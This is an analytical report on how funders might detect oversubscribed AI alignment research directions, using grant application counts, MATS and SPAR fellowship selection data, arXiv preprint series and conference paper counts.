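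One of the steepest increases was in the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. Naddaf (2025) reported in *Nature* that applications rose by nearly 65 percent in one year. In the 2025 call, 1,610 of 17,066 applicants won a fellowship, a success rate that Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) puts at 9.6 percent. If applications had stayed at the previous year's level, the same number of fellowships would have meant a success rate of nearly 16 percent.

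It isn't clear how much of this growth AI caused. Science|Business quotes a Danish minister who blames AI for the surge, but it also points to other factors. American researchers, for example, had new reasons to look to Europe in 2025, when their government cut science funding. Studies of funded grants can't settle the question either. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) looked for signs of AI writing in 221,425 abstracts, but all of them came from successful proposals. To estimate how many additional applications AI produced, a researcher would also need the unsuccessful proposals and some idea of who would have applied without AI.

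Some applicants may have good reason to use AI. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large American universities and estimated how much of each text a language model had written. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement had a funding probability about four percentage points higher than those with low involvement, even among proposals by the same investigator. The study found no significant association at the National Science Foundation. The NIH result doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since investigators might use it more on the projects they care most about.

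AI may also make it harder to separate serious applications from weak ones. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* found that only about 5 percent of Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals now fall below the 70 percent quality threshold, compared with about 20 percent in earlier years. Even a count limited to applications above a fixed score could therefore rise because of better writing rather than better projects.

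These changes make the Long-Term Future Fund's 90 applications a month in 2023 a poor baseline for 2026. Applications to general funders are a better baseline. If an alignment funder's applications had grown by 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, that would only have matched the average for the 12 funders in the institute's data and would not indicate unusual interest in alignment. Counting people instead of applications would also help, because the investigator with 40 proposals would count once, but it would still include people who applied only because AI had made it easy.

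Funders' attempts to limit applications will distort the counts in the other direction. Besides NIH's limit, in April 2026 the European Research Council announced "painful measures" to restrict applications (Grove, 2026, *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*). A fall in applications after such a change would not mean that fewer researchers wanted the money.

### Which direction the applicants want

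Even an accurate total doesn't show which research directions are crowded. Suppose applications to an alignment funder rise from 400 to 440 in a year. That modest growth could combine a rise from 100 to 180 in interpretability applications with a fall from 300 to 260 in all others. The Alignment Project's total of more than 800 applications is consistent with a pattern like this or its opposite.

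A call for one research direction avoids the problem. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes a round that drew over 100 applications for research on AI systems that accept correction. The grantmaker judged about 75 percent of them not promising, so perhaps 25 were worth considering. The Schmidt Sciences call that closed in May 2026, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, could give a count for interpretability alone. But it concentrated on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models, so the count would miss interpretability researchers with other interests.

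Funders with broad calls could publish the same information by asking applicants to name a main research direction and reporting how many distinct people chose each one. It would also help to report how many of those people passed a fixed quality bar. If interpretability applications doubled and the number above the bar also doubled, the direction might simply need more money. If the number above the bar hardly changed, the newcomers would be adding few good projects, which is closer to oversubscription. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because reviewers' standards can drift and a weak proposal may come from someone who would do well with a better mentor.

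The Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, has promised to publish quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause area, the first before the end of 2026 (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). A cause area such as technical AI safety is much broader than a research direction, so these reports might not separate interpretability from scalable oversight. The fund also plans to accept applications all year, which would avoid gaps between rounds.

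Such gaps are a serious weakness of application counts, because a closed call receives no applications however many people are interested. When a fund shuts down, its series ends and its applicants are counted in other funders' totals. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund transferred almost all its applications, where it had permission, to a new joint platform called Lightcone Commons. Someone who saw only the platform's first total could mistake these transfers for new demand.

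The Alignment Project has also stopped taking applications. When the AI Security Institute announced the first grants, it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. It now says on the project's website that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Without a second round for comparison, outsiders can't tell from the 800 applications in 2025 whether interest in alignment has since grown or fallen.

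## Demand for places with mentors

Applicants to mentorship programs usually choose which mentors they want to work with. Each mentor studies particular questions, so these choices, unlike most grant totals, show something about which research directions newcomers prefer. MATS has published unusually detailed figures on these choices.

Applicants to the summer 2026 MATS program, its tenth cohort, first chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and graded the rest. Those who did well enough then applied to individual streams. The mentors in each stream reviewed these applications, often with an interview or a work test, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to those near the top and put the others on a waiting list. For its current round, MATS also asks applicants to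 rank the streams, and a matching process combines their rankings with the mentors' rankings.

A grant database might list a physicist's application only under "AI safety". If the same physicist applies to four interpretability streams and one control stream, their preference for interpretability is much clearer.

Most of the figures come from MATS (2026), a website with 31 analyses of fellow selection, dated 10 May 2026. The site names no author, but it draws on MATS's internal records and recommends changes to the next round. It also mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. In *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, the commentary describes a modest decline in the share of applicants with doctoral-level education, but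 the table shows the share rising from 20 to 28 percent over four cohorts and then dropping to 8 percent. The tables are safer to rely on, although they also have small inconsistencies.

### Applications by cohort

Completed applications to MATS nearly doubled between the sixth and tenth cohorts.

| Cohort | Program | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
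| 6 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 | |
| 7 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 | |
| 8 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| 9 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| 10 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Summer programs attract more people than winter ones, perhaps because students are free then, so the 71 percent jump from the ninth cohort to the tenth is partly seasonal. The total of 2,210 includes seven duplicates, so some of MATS's tables use 2,203.

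MATS itself caused some of the growth. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the program recruited more applicants than usual for the tenth cohort because it had a new central review to narrow them down. It had also just started to advertise. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview recorded while applications for the tenth cohort were open, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd mentioned sponsoring the podcast and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

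Kidd estimated that applications were growing by 40 to 70 percent a year, compared with about 25 percent for the AI safety field. If both figures are right, a growing share of applicants will not find work in the field. That would be a problem for the applicants, but a funder couldn't infer from it whether any research direction has too many people, or which one.

Later cohorts will be harder to compare with these. In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two programs a year to three, and it has since added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. Rejected applicants can now reapply after a few months, which could raise the yearly number of applications without adding any people. Or the same number of people might spread over three rounds, making each round look smaller.

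### Interpretability, evaluations and control

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts most of the tenth cohort's empirical streams into groups. The three largest are interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon), and control and oversight.

| Group | Applicants | Streams | Applicants per stream | Applicants whom a mentor in the group ranked |
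|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 604 | 8 | 76 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 699 | 11 | 64 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 627 | 13 | 48 | 59 (9.4%) |

Interpretability had the fewest applicants of the three groups, but it appears to be the most competitive on both measures, which fits its reputation as a crowded direction. It had the most applicants per stream only because it also had the fewest streams. If control and oversight had run eight streams for its 627 applicants, it would have had 78 applicants per stream, slightly more than interpretability.

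The ratio also tends to fall when a group gains streams, because each applicant counts once per group but can apply to every stream in it. Suppose MATS added a ninth interpretability stream, and everyone who applied to it also applied to at least one of the other eight. The ratio would drop from 76 to 67, even though the new mentor had plenty of applicants and nobody had lost interest in interpretability.

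The difference between the shares of applicants that mentors ranked, 6.8 and 9.4 percent, is fairly small. If the applicants to interpretability and to control were two independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Many people applied to both, so the samples aren't independent and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the two areas.

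MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* lists 9,143 applications to 46 streams, or about 199 per stream. This is a better guide to a mentor's workload than the ratios of 76, 64 and 48, which count each person only once within a group. Streams within a group differ much more than the groups do. In the evaluations group, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham's stream had 362 applicants and ranked 3 of them (0.8 percent), while Neev Parikh's had 82 and ranked 9 (11 percent).

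The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey had 396 applicants and ranked 5 of them. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, ranked a similar share, 4 of 314, so Sharkey's figures are not strong evidence that interpretability was especially crowded. An applicant's chances seem to have depended at least as much on the particular stream as on the research direction.

### Mentors and money

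The number of applicants per stream rises when interest grows or when mentoring capacity shrinks. Capacity depends on how many suitable people are willing to mentor and how many places someone will pay for. Suppose a direction has 400 applicants and eight streams, or 50 applicants per stream. If the number of applicants rises to 600, the ratio rises to 75. If instead three mentors leave and their streams close, the ratio rises to 80. A funder who mistook this for a surge of newcomers might cut support for a direction that had just become smaller.

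Funding can limit the number of places even when mentors are willing to take more trainees. In winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford all the trainees its mentors wanted. A cut in funding would therefore have made every research direction look more competitive.

The number of places also depends on the organisers' views about research. MATS has said that it asked advisors to rate prospective mentors and recommend how many trainees each should have. It generally accepted mentors rated 7 out of 10 or higher, and chose some of those rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse. After winter 2023–24 it also planned to reduce interpretability's share of the program. If that plan still affected the choice of mentors in 2026, it would have reduced the number of interpretability streams and raised the number of applicants for each. The high ratio would then partly reflect MATS's earlier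 judgement that it had too much interpretability.

Streams also vary in size. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a "megastream" in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations share a single application, while other streams have one mentor. Applicants per place would be a fairer measure than applicants per stream, but MATS's tables don't give the number of places for each direction.

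### Applicants per offer

The figures for tracks do include offers, so they allow a test of whether the ratio measures crowding. If it does, it should be highest in the areas where people believe there are too many researchers.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Applicants per offer | Applicants ranked by a mentor, per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 19 | 1.3 |
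| Theory | 687 | 36 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 46 | 2.3 |

The empirical track, which contains most of the interpretability streams, has the fewest applicants per offer. Compute infrastructure has nearly three times as many per offer, even though it attracted the fewest applicants overall, because it had very few places. One more offer would have lowered its ratio from 46 to 40. The ratio is therefore better for identifying tracks with few places than tracks with too many researchers.

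These figures are only a rough guide, because applicants could choose several tracks and are counted in each one. The offers in the table add up to 186, but only 126 people received one. For example, someone who chose both compute infrastructure and empirical research, then joined an empirical stream, counts as an offer in both rows.

The last column of the table is more useful to a funder. As MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains, cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people mentors can rank. Mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 were left on the waiting list. Of the more than 2,000 applicants who received no offer, these 63 are the ones a mentor had judged good enough to rank.

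On this measure, compute infrastructure had 1.7 times as many people per offer as the empirical track, instead of nearly three times. Theory also moves up, with about two ranked applicants for every offer. A funder might reasonably conclude that suitable people could fill more theory places. Such excess demand is a reason to add places rather than to steer people away from theory.

However, mentors who expect only two or three places have little reason to rank twenty people. The waiting list therefore probably understates how many applicants they would have accepted with more places, and the gap may be larger in some tracks than in others.

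### What people mean by applying to a stream

MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream. Another of its tables shows only 804 people reaching that stage because it uses a different database field. The group totals are based on the lists of streams people applied to, so 1,059 is the right number to compare them with.

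These people applied to between eight and nine streams on average. The 160 who applied to more than 15 made up 15 percent of the applicants but sent about 40 percent of the applications. The total number of stream applications therefore gives a lot of weight to a small number of people who have broad interests or strongly want to get in somewhere.

The groups overlap heavily for the same reason. The applicant counts for interpretability, evaluations and control add up to 1,930, nearly twice the number of people who applied to any stream, so at least 436 people must have applied to more than one of the three groups. Many of them apparently saw interpretability and control as acceptable alternatives, so if a funder reduced places in one, the same people might work in the other.

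Applying widely also looks like a good strategy. Mentors ranked 5.5 percent of the people who applied to one or two streams, compared with 17.5 percent of those who applied to between 6 and 10, and nearly 30 percent of those who applied to between 16 and 20. According to the commentary, this is mostly because stronger applicants apply more widely. Yet in the model that includes both the number of streams and the applicant's score, the number of streams has the larger coefficient (0.28, compared with 0.19). The score may not capture qualities that mentors notice, so this doesn't prove that an extra application helps. Applicants who see these figures may still decide to apply to more streams.

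The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time remote program, openly recommends applying to several projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 it accepted 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects, 20 percent of those who applied to three to five, and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), recorded spending 9 hours on the SPAR application and 22 on the MATS one in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. An application to a stream is thus a stronger sign of interest than a 300-word form, but a much weaker one than a decision to spend years on a subject.

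Applicants' rankings of streams could show demand more clearly, because each person has only one first choice. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* compares these rankings with the results for the 108 people who accepted an offer. Forty of them, or 37 percent, joined their first preference, and 61 percent joined one of their top three. Another 17 percent joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. The number of fellows in each direction therefore depends on mentors' choices as well as fellows' preferences, so counting fellows instead of preferences would miss people who wanted interpretability and ended up elsewhere.

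Even an applicant's first choice may reflect the mentor's appeal more than the subject's. SPAR has found that well-known mentors and prestigious organisations usually attract more applicants. In autumn 2025, applications per project ranged from 5 to 249. SPAR now labels projects that have few applications, and it warns that their places can fill quickly once the label attracts attention. The label probably helps applicants, but it evens out the counts and so hides some of the original differences in demand.

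The interpretability figures also leave out the stream run by Neel Nanda, a popular mentor who has worked with about 60 MATS trainees. Nanda has a separate selection process, in which Kidd says applicants spend about ten hours on an interpretability project. Including this stream would raise the number of interpretability streams to nine, so the ratio of applicants to streams would increase only if at least 76 people had applied to Nanda and to no other interpretability stream. That seems quite possible, but the tables don't show whether that many did.

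Comparisons with earlier cohorts are even harder because each stream reviewed its own applicants until the tenth cohort. Most of the 604 people who applied to interpretability streams in 2026 had first passed a central review, and an unknown number who wanted to study interpretability had already dropped out. If interpretability streams turned out to have fewer applicants each than in 2024, the new review alone could explain the difference.

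### Other fellowships

MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. In the tenth cohort, just under 6 percent of applicants received an offer. That drop is smaller than the difference between mentors in winter 2023–24, when the least selective mentor's acceptance rate was nearly 13 times that of the most selective.

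Other programs have similarly low acceptance rates. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts around 3 percent of its applicants and puts the range for similar programs at 1 to 5 percent. Kidd recalled a rate of about 2 percent for the Anthropic Fellows program and thought the company's name was part of the reason. MATS's rate at the time was 4 or 5 percent of everyone who filled in the initial form, or about 7 percent of those who went on to apply to streams, so the same program can look more or less selective depending on which applicants are counted.

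An acceptance rate can also stay low for years while the program changes a great deal. A commenter on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates in AI safety programs had been roughly constant for two years because capacity had grown along with interest. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If its acceptance rate stayed the same, its applications must have grown about two and a half times. If a funder stopped adding places, a fellowship's acceptance rate could fall within a single round. NIH's rate fell in a similar way after 2003, but more slowly.

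SPAR has grown particularly fast. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026. Applications later grew even faster. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, which would be at least 8 percent of applicants if each person applied only once.

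Kairos found that many more of the new applications were weak, although the number of strong ones had also increased. Many applicants said recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had made them interested. A rise like this affects every research direction to some extent, so a funder would have to compare any growth in interpretability applications with the program's overall growth of 150 percent.

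The funder would need the number of applications in each research direction to make that comparison. SPAR already publishes its projects by category. Its spring 2026 list had 18 projects in mechanistic interpretability and about 58 in alignment, evaluations and control, though some may belong to more than one category. SPAR could add how many distinct people applied to each category, and how many of them its mentors would have accepted if they had more places.

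## Preprint volume

Preprint volume lags behind applications, which show what people hope to work on. Researchers post a preprint only after they have chosen a direction, carried out the project and written it up, so this month's preprints reflect decisions made months ago.

### Leading, coincident or lagging

Preprint volume is a lagging indicator of oversubscription if everyone enters a direction at once, for example after a single call. Oversubscription depends on the people working in the direction now, and their preprints come later. Preprint volume may not lag if people arrive at different times.

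Crowding can also build up slowly. Suppose a direction has 40 researchers, gains five a month from January, and becomes oversubscribed when it reaches 100 the following January. If projects take nine months, preprints start to rise in October, three months before the reference event, and reach the volume that 100 researchers produce nine months after it. An observer who looks for the start of a rise therefore gets a short lead, but needs most of it to check that the rise isn't noise, while one who waits for a particular level detects the crowding only after the direction is oversubscribed.

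Preprint volume is a roughly coincident indicator of crowding that takes a year or more to develop, and a lagging indicator of a sudden influx. It would be leading only if crowding took much longer to build than a project takes to finish. It may also miss oversubscription altogether. If a direction's best problems run out, or another direction becomes more promising, an additional researcher contributes less there than elsewhere, even if no one has joined and preprint volume hasn't risen.

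### Building a series

Most machine-learning preprints go to arXiv, a free server that records each paper's title, abstract, subject categories and submission date. The first step in counting a research direction's preprints is to decide which papers belong to it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data project posted on the forum LessWrong, did this for 23 directions by searching titles and abstracts for any of several synonyms, within categories chosen for each direction. It then counted the matches by submission date.

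Preprint counts depend heavily on the search terms. The project's first interpretability search included the bare word "interpretability", which caught papers from all over machine learning. Without it, the search relied on "mechanistic interpretability" and the names of two techniques, sparse autoencoders and probing, and the count fell severalfold. The project also attributes much of the apparent growth in its earlier series to having widened its searches over time. Running each improved search on every year avoids this problem.

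Even a fixed search can drift. If N papers truly belong to a direction, the search finds a share R of them, and a share P of its results are correct, the count will be

C = N × R / P

If authors adopt the search's vocabulary and R, the share of relevant papers it finds, rises from 60 to 75 percent, the count grows by 25 percent with no additional papers. The term "agent foundations", which refers to the mathematical study of idealised agents, barely appears on arXiv before 2024, although the work is much older. A language model that reads each abstract depends less on exact words. With either method, someone should read a sample of the results from each year to estimate P, the share that are relevant, and check how many known papers were found to estimate R.

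The project's figures for 2021 to 2025 include a combined count of safety preprints in which each paper appears once. They also cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of the models' outputs.

| Year | Safety preprints | Interpretability | RLHF | Interpretability per 100 safety preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 | 20 |
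| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 | 19 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 | 14 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 | 12 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 | 17 |

Interpretability preprints increased every year, but until 2024 they grew more slowly than safety preprints as a whole. The last column gives only an approximate share because the two counts come from separate searches. RLHF preprints grew 71-fold, mainly because RLHF became a standard way to train commercial models. Many of the people who wrote them probably never considered working on alignment, so this growth is poor evidence about where alignment researchers have gone.

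A direction's share of all machine-learning preprints also depends on which preprints are counted as machine learning. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, estimated that arXiv's machine-learning category grew by 18 percent a year between January 2022 and November 2025, while its artificial intelligence category grew by 47 percent. A direction growing by 30 percent a year would have gained about 10 percent a year relative to the machine-learning category and lost about 11 percent a year relative to the artificial intelligence category.

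Sources also disagree about the growth of a single category. Avasthi (2026) reported that artificial intelligence submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, whereas Contaldi's figures imply that they roughly doubled. Contaldi counted every paper listed in the category, including those with a different main category. The difference might arise if Avasthi counted only papers whose main category was artificial intelligence. A funder should use the same counting rule throughout.

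### Detecting a rise

A cumulative-sum test can find a lasting rise that is too small to stand out in any single month. Suppose a direction has averaged 10 preprints per 1,000 machine-learning preprints, with a standard deviation of 2. The test works as follows:

1. Subtract 11 from each month's figure. This is slightly more than the average, so that trivial excesses don't accumulate.
2. Add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.
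3. Give a warning when the sum reaches 8.

| Month | Preprints per 1,000 | Difference from 11 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| February | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| March | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| April | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 13 | +2 | 2 |
| June | 12 | +1 | 3 |
| July | 14 | +3 | 6 |
| August | 13 | +2 | 8 |

The warning comes in August, although August's figure is no higher than May's. The sum was last at zero in April, so the rise probably began in May.

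If the monthly figures vary independently and follow a normal distribution, this rule would give a false warning about once every 28 years. It would take about eight months on average to detect a lasting rise from 10 to 12. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 would cut that to about six months, but false warnings would come every 10 years. A funder who watched ten directions would then get one almost every year. Jon Kleinberg's burst detection, a common alternative, assumes that papers arrive at either a normal or a raised rate. It penalizes switches to the raised rate, so it doesn't flag brief jumps.

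Oversubscription is hard to detect in small research directions with any test, because chance variation is large relative to their monthly preprint counts. Interpretability had 69 preprints in 2021, or fewer than six a month, and chance alone would make a count that small vary by about 40 percent. By 2025 there were about 55 a month, and the chance variation was about 14 percent. Quarterly counts are steadier, but they delay the warning.

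A test that assumes a fixed average also fails if the series was already growing. Contaldi handled this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of arXiv's monthly submissions, because steady percentage growth is a straight line on that scale. The model adjusts for the time of year and the number of weekdays in each month. A search then tries a bend in the line at every possible month and keeps the bend only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for the added complexity. Across all of arXiv, the search found that growth sped up in mid-2022 and again between December 2025 and February 2026. An AI agent did most of the work in under four hours, so a funder could cheaply build a similar series for each alignment direction.

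### Why counts of safety papers differ so much

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023. That is an average of 7,500 a year, compared with between 351 and 890 a year in the LessWrong project's count for 2021 to 2023. In ETO's later data, for 2019 to 2024, American organisations account for 11,829 articles, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

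ETO counts journal and conference articles as well as preprints, but most of the gap probably comes from how it defines safety research. ETO trained a classifier to find papers on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Its *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, gender bias and detecting unfamiliar inputs among the largest clusters of papers. Someone who studies bias in hiring software is doing safety research by this definition, but is unlikely to compete with an alignment researcher for problems or mentors.

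*The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new arXiv papers, reviewed 978 papers for its weekly digest in one week of March 2026 and 856 in the next. At those rates it would review between 45,000 and 51,000 a year, about twelve times the LessWrong project's total for 2025, though the model may reject many of them.

A broad count can hide a change that matters to a funder. In the LessWrong project's data, safety preprints doubled between 2022 and 2023, an increase of 463, but the same increase would raise ETO's yearly average by only 6 percent. To measure oversubscription, a funder needs a definition narrow enough that most of the people it covers could plausibly work on each other's problems.

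### More papers from the same people

If AI tools let each researcher write more papers, preprint volume can rise while the number of researchers stays the same. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million preprints and estimated that scientists on arXiv posted 36 percent more papers after they began writing with language models. The estimates ranged from 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the author's background.

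*Scientific production in the era of large language models* dated each scientist's adoption of the tools from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method creates an apparent increase in output even if the tools have no effect. If the detector flags each paper with a probability of 20 percent, it has a 20 percent chance of flagging someone who posts one paper in a month and a 59 percent chance of flagging someone who posts four. The first detection therefore tends to fall in a month when the scientist posts more papers than usual. The month before, which serves as the baseline, can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have fewer papers.

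Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Their reconstruction of the original result gave an average increase of about 43 percent. Flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45 percent, and flagging at random gave about 35 percent. The 36 percent estimate is therefore weak evidence that AI affects output, though these results don't rule out an effect. Both analyses also left out the main AI categories, where most alignment preprints appear. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites other estimates of 15 percent for 2023 and 36 percent for 2024, but these also depend on inferring AI use from the text.

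Contaldi avoided the problem by comparing fields instead of looking for AI-written text. Outside computer science, submissions from December 2025 to September 2026 were 17 percent above their earlier trend, after the release of models able to work on long tasks by themselves. Mathematics submissions doubled in a year. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category were slightly below trend, which suggests that alignment preprints may not have jumped suddenly. However, submissions in that category were already growing 47 percent a year, and some of that growth may have come from AI tools.

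Counting authors instead of papers would only partly solve the problem. Between September 2025 and September 2026, mathematicians who posted anything went from an average of 1.11 papers a month to 1.27, but the number of distinct authors rose by 64 percent. AI tools may have helped people finish papers they would otherwise have abandoned, and a count of authors would include those people as newcomers.

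Dividing by all machine-learning preprints removes AI's effect on output only if AI raises output equally in every area. If AI raised output by 40 percent in interpretability and 20 percent elsewhere, interpretability's share would grow by about a sixth with no new researchers. Such differences are plausible. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22 percent of computer science papers by September 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which presents the same analysis, reports higher levels in more crowded research areas and among authors who post preprints often. AI could therefore be inflating the counts most in the research directions a funder is worried about.

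### Relabelling

New funding can change what researchers call their work before it changes what they do. Suppose 100 groups study how image classifiers represent objects, and a funder announces grants for interpretability. If 20 of the groups add "interpretability" to their next abstracts, a keyword search will find 20 more papers even though no group has changed what it studies.

Timing can help to identify relabelled work. Open Philanthropy expected projects from its 2025 call to last at least six months, so a jump in preprints within two or three months of such a call would consist mostly of work already under way. A funder could also compare how often papers mention the direction with how often they mention its methods. If the number of papers that mention interpretability doubles while the number that use its usual techniques stays level, relabelling is a likely explanation. Researchers'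 earlier papers offer another check, since someone who used the same methods on the same models two years ago has probably not changed direction.

Some relabelling is harmless or even useful. A group that adopts an alignment label may start reading alignment papers and choose different questions. Labels can also disappear while the work continues, as happened with reward modelling, which is now mostly called RLHF.

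### Work that never reaches arXiv

A good deal of alignment research appears only on forums and company websites. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts conference papers and lists reports and blog posts among the work it misses. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of papers, and its compiler has been looking for a way to add forum and blog posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

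ArXiv counts are particularly likely to miss interpretability work. Some of the direction's founding work came out in the online journal Distill in 2020 and on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site from 2021, so an arXiv count understates its early size. The count would also overstate later growth if researchers moved to arXiv. For example, a direction that produced 50 pieces of work every year would appear to double if the number on arXiv rose from 20 to 40.

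Forum posts could give an earlier signal than preprints, because a researcher can describe a preliminary result without writing a full paper. They vary too much in length and effort for each to count as one preprint, so a funder would do better to track them separately and exclude posts that later became papers.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has changed its rules several times since October 2025, and two of the changes could disturb a series for alignment. On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science would need to pass peer review before submission. According to The Decoder, ordinary research papers were not affected. A direction with many surveys and position papers could therefore seem to shrink, and the simplest correction is to leave such papers out of every year.

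The other change came in January 2026. People submitting to arXiv for the first time now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas an institutional email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). This could delay or exclude some of the newcomers a funder wants to detect. A fellow with an experienced mentor should have little trouble getting an endorsement, but an independent researcher might.

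Neither change caused an obvious break in submissions to computer science as a whole. Contaldi found that these were 33 percent higher in January to September 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 24 percent the year before. A break in a small research direction could still go unnoticed in a total that large.

arXiv has applied a limit of two new submissions a month per person in every category since 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 and that moderators needed time to adapt. The limit hasn't reduced the total so far. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so a mentor with five papers in a month can leave the submissions to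 co-authors. arXiv also suspends authors for one year if they submit unchecked AI output (CERN Courier, 2026).

### Overlap as a better sign of crowding

The contents of preprints can show whether newcomers are working on the same problems as everyone else or on new ones, which a count alone can't. If 100 papers each address a problem picked at random from 1,000, about 9 percent of them will share a problem with another paper. With 200 papers the figure rises to 18 percent, but if the number of problems also doubles, it stays at about 9 percent.

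To measure overlap between preprints, a researcher could convert each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then find the most similar paper posted in the previous six months. Reading a sample of the closest pairs would show how similar two abstracts must be before the papers address the same question. A researcher could also count how often separate teams post the same result within a few weeks of each other. Authors often acknowledge such cases under the heading "concurrent work", which makes them fairly easy to find.

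Some overlap is deliberate replication, and a reader would need to separate it from accidental duplication. AI tools could also produce many slight variations on one paper. But if a growing share of teams find that someone else has just answered their question, some of them would probably have contributed more elsewhere. The series from ETO and the LessWrong project sort alignment and safety papers by topic but don't measure how much the papers overlap. The LessWrong project's list would be a reasonable place to start measuring overlap.

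## Published papers and citations

Papers must pass peer review before they are published, usually months after they appear as preprints, and citations come later still. Both are therefore lagging indicators of a sudden influx into a research direction. Universities and funders are more familiar with them than with any other indicators, and outsiders can check them without asking a funder for its files.

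### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three large machine learning conferences: ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The team then divided the safety papers into 17 subdomains and scored, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to each paper.

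| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Two conferences accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did in 2025. The steepest rise came in 2024, when safety papers nearly quadrupled while total accepted papers grew by about a third. Much of that work must have started in 2023 or earlier. Silva's separate count of ten conferences gives a similar share for 2025, 6.4 percent. This mildly supports the first count, but both counts relied on language models and could share some errors.

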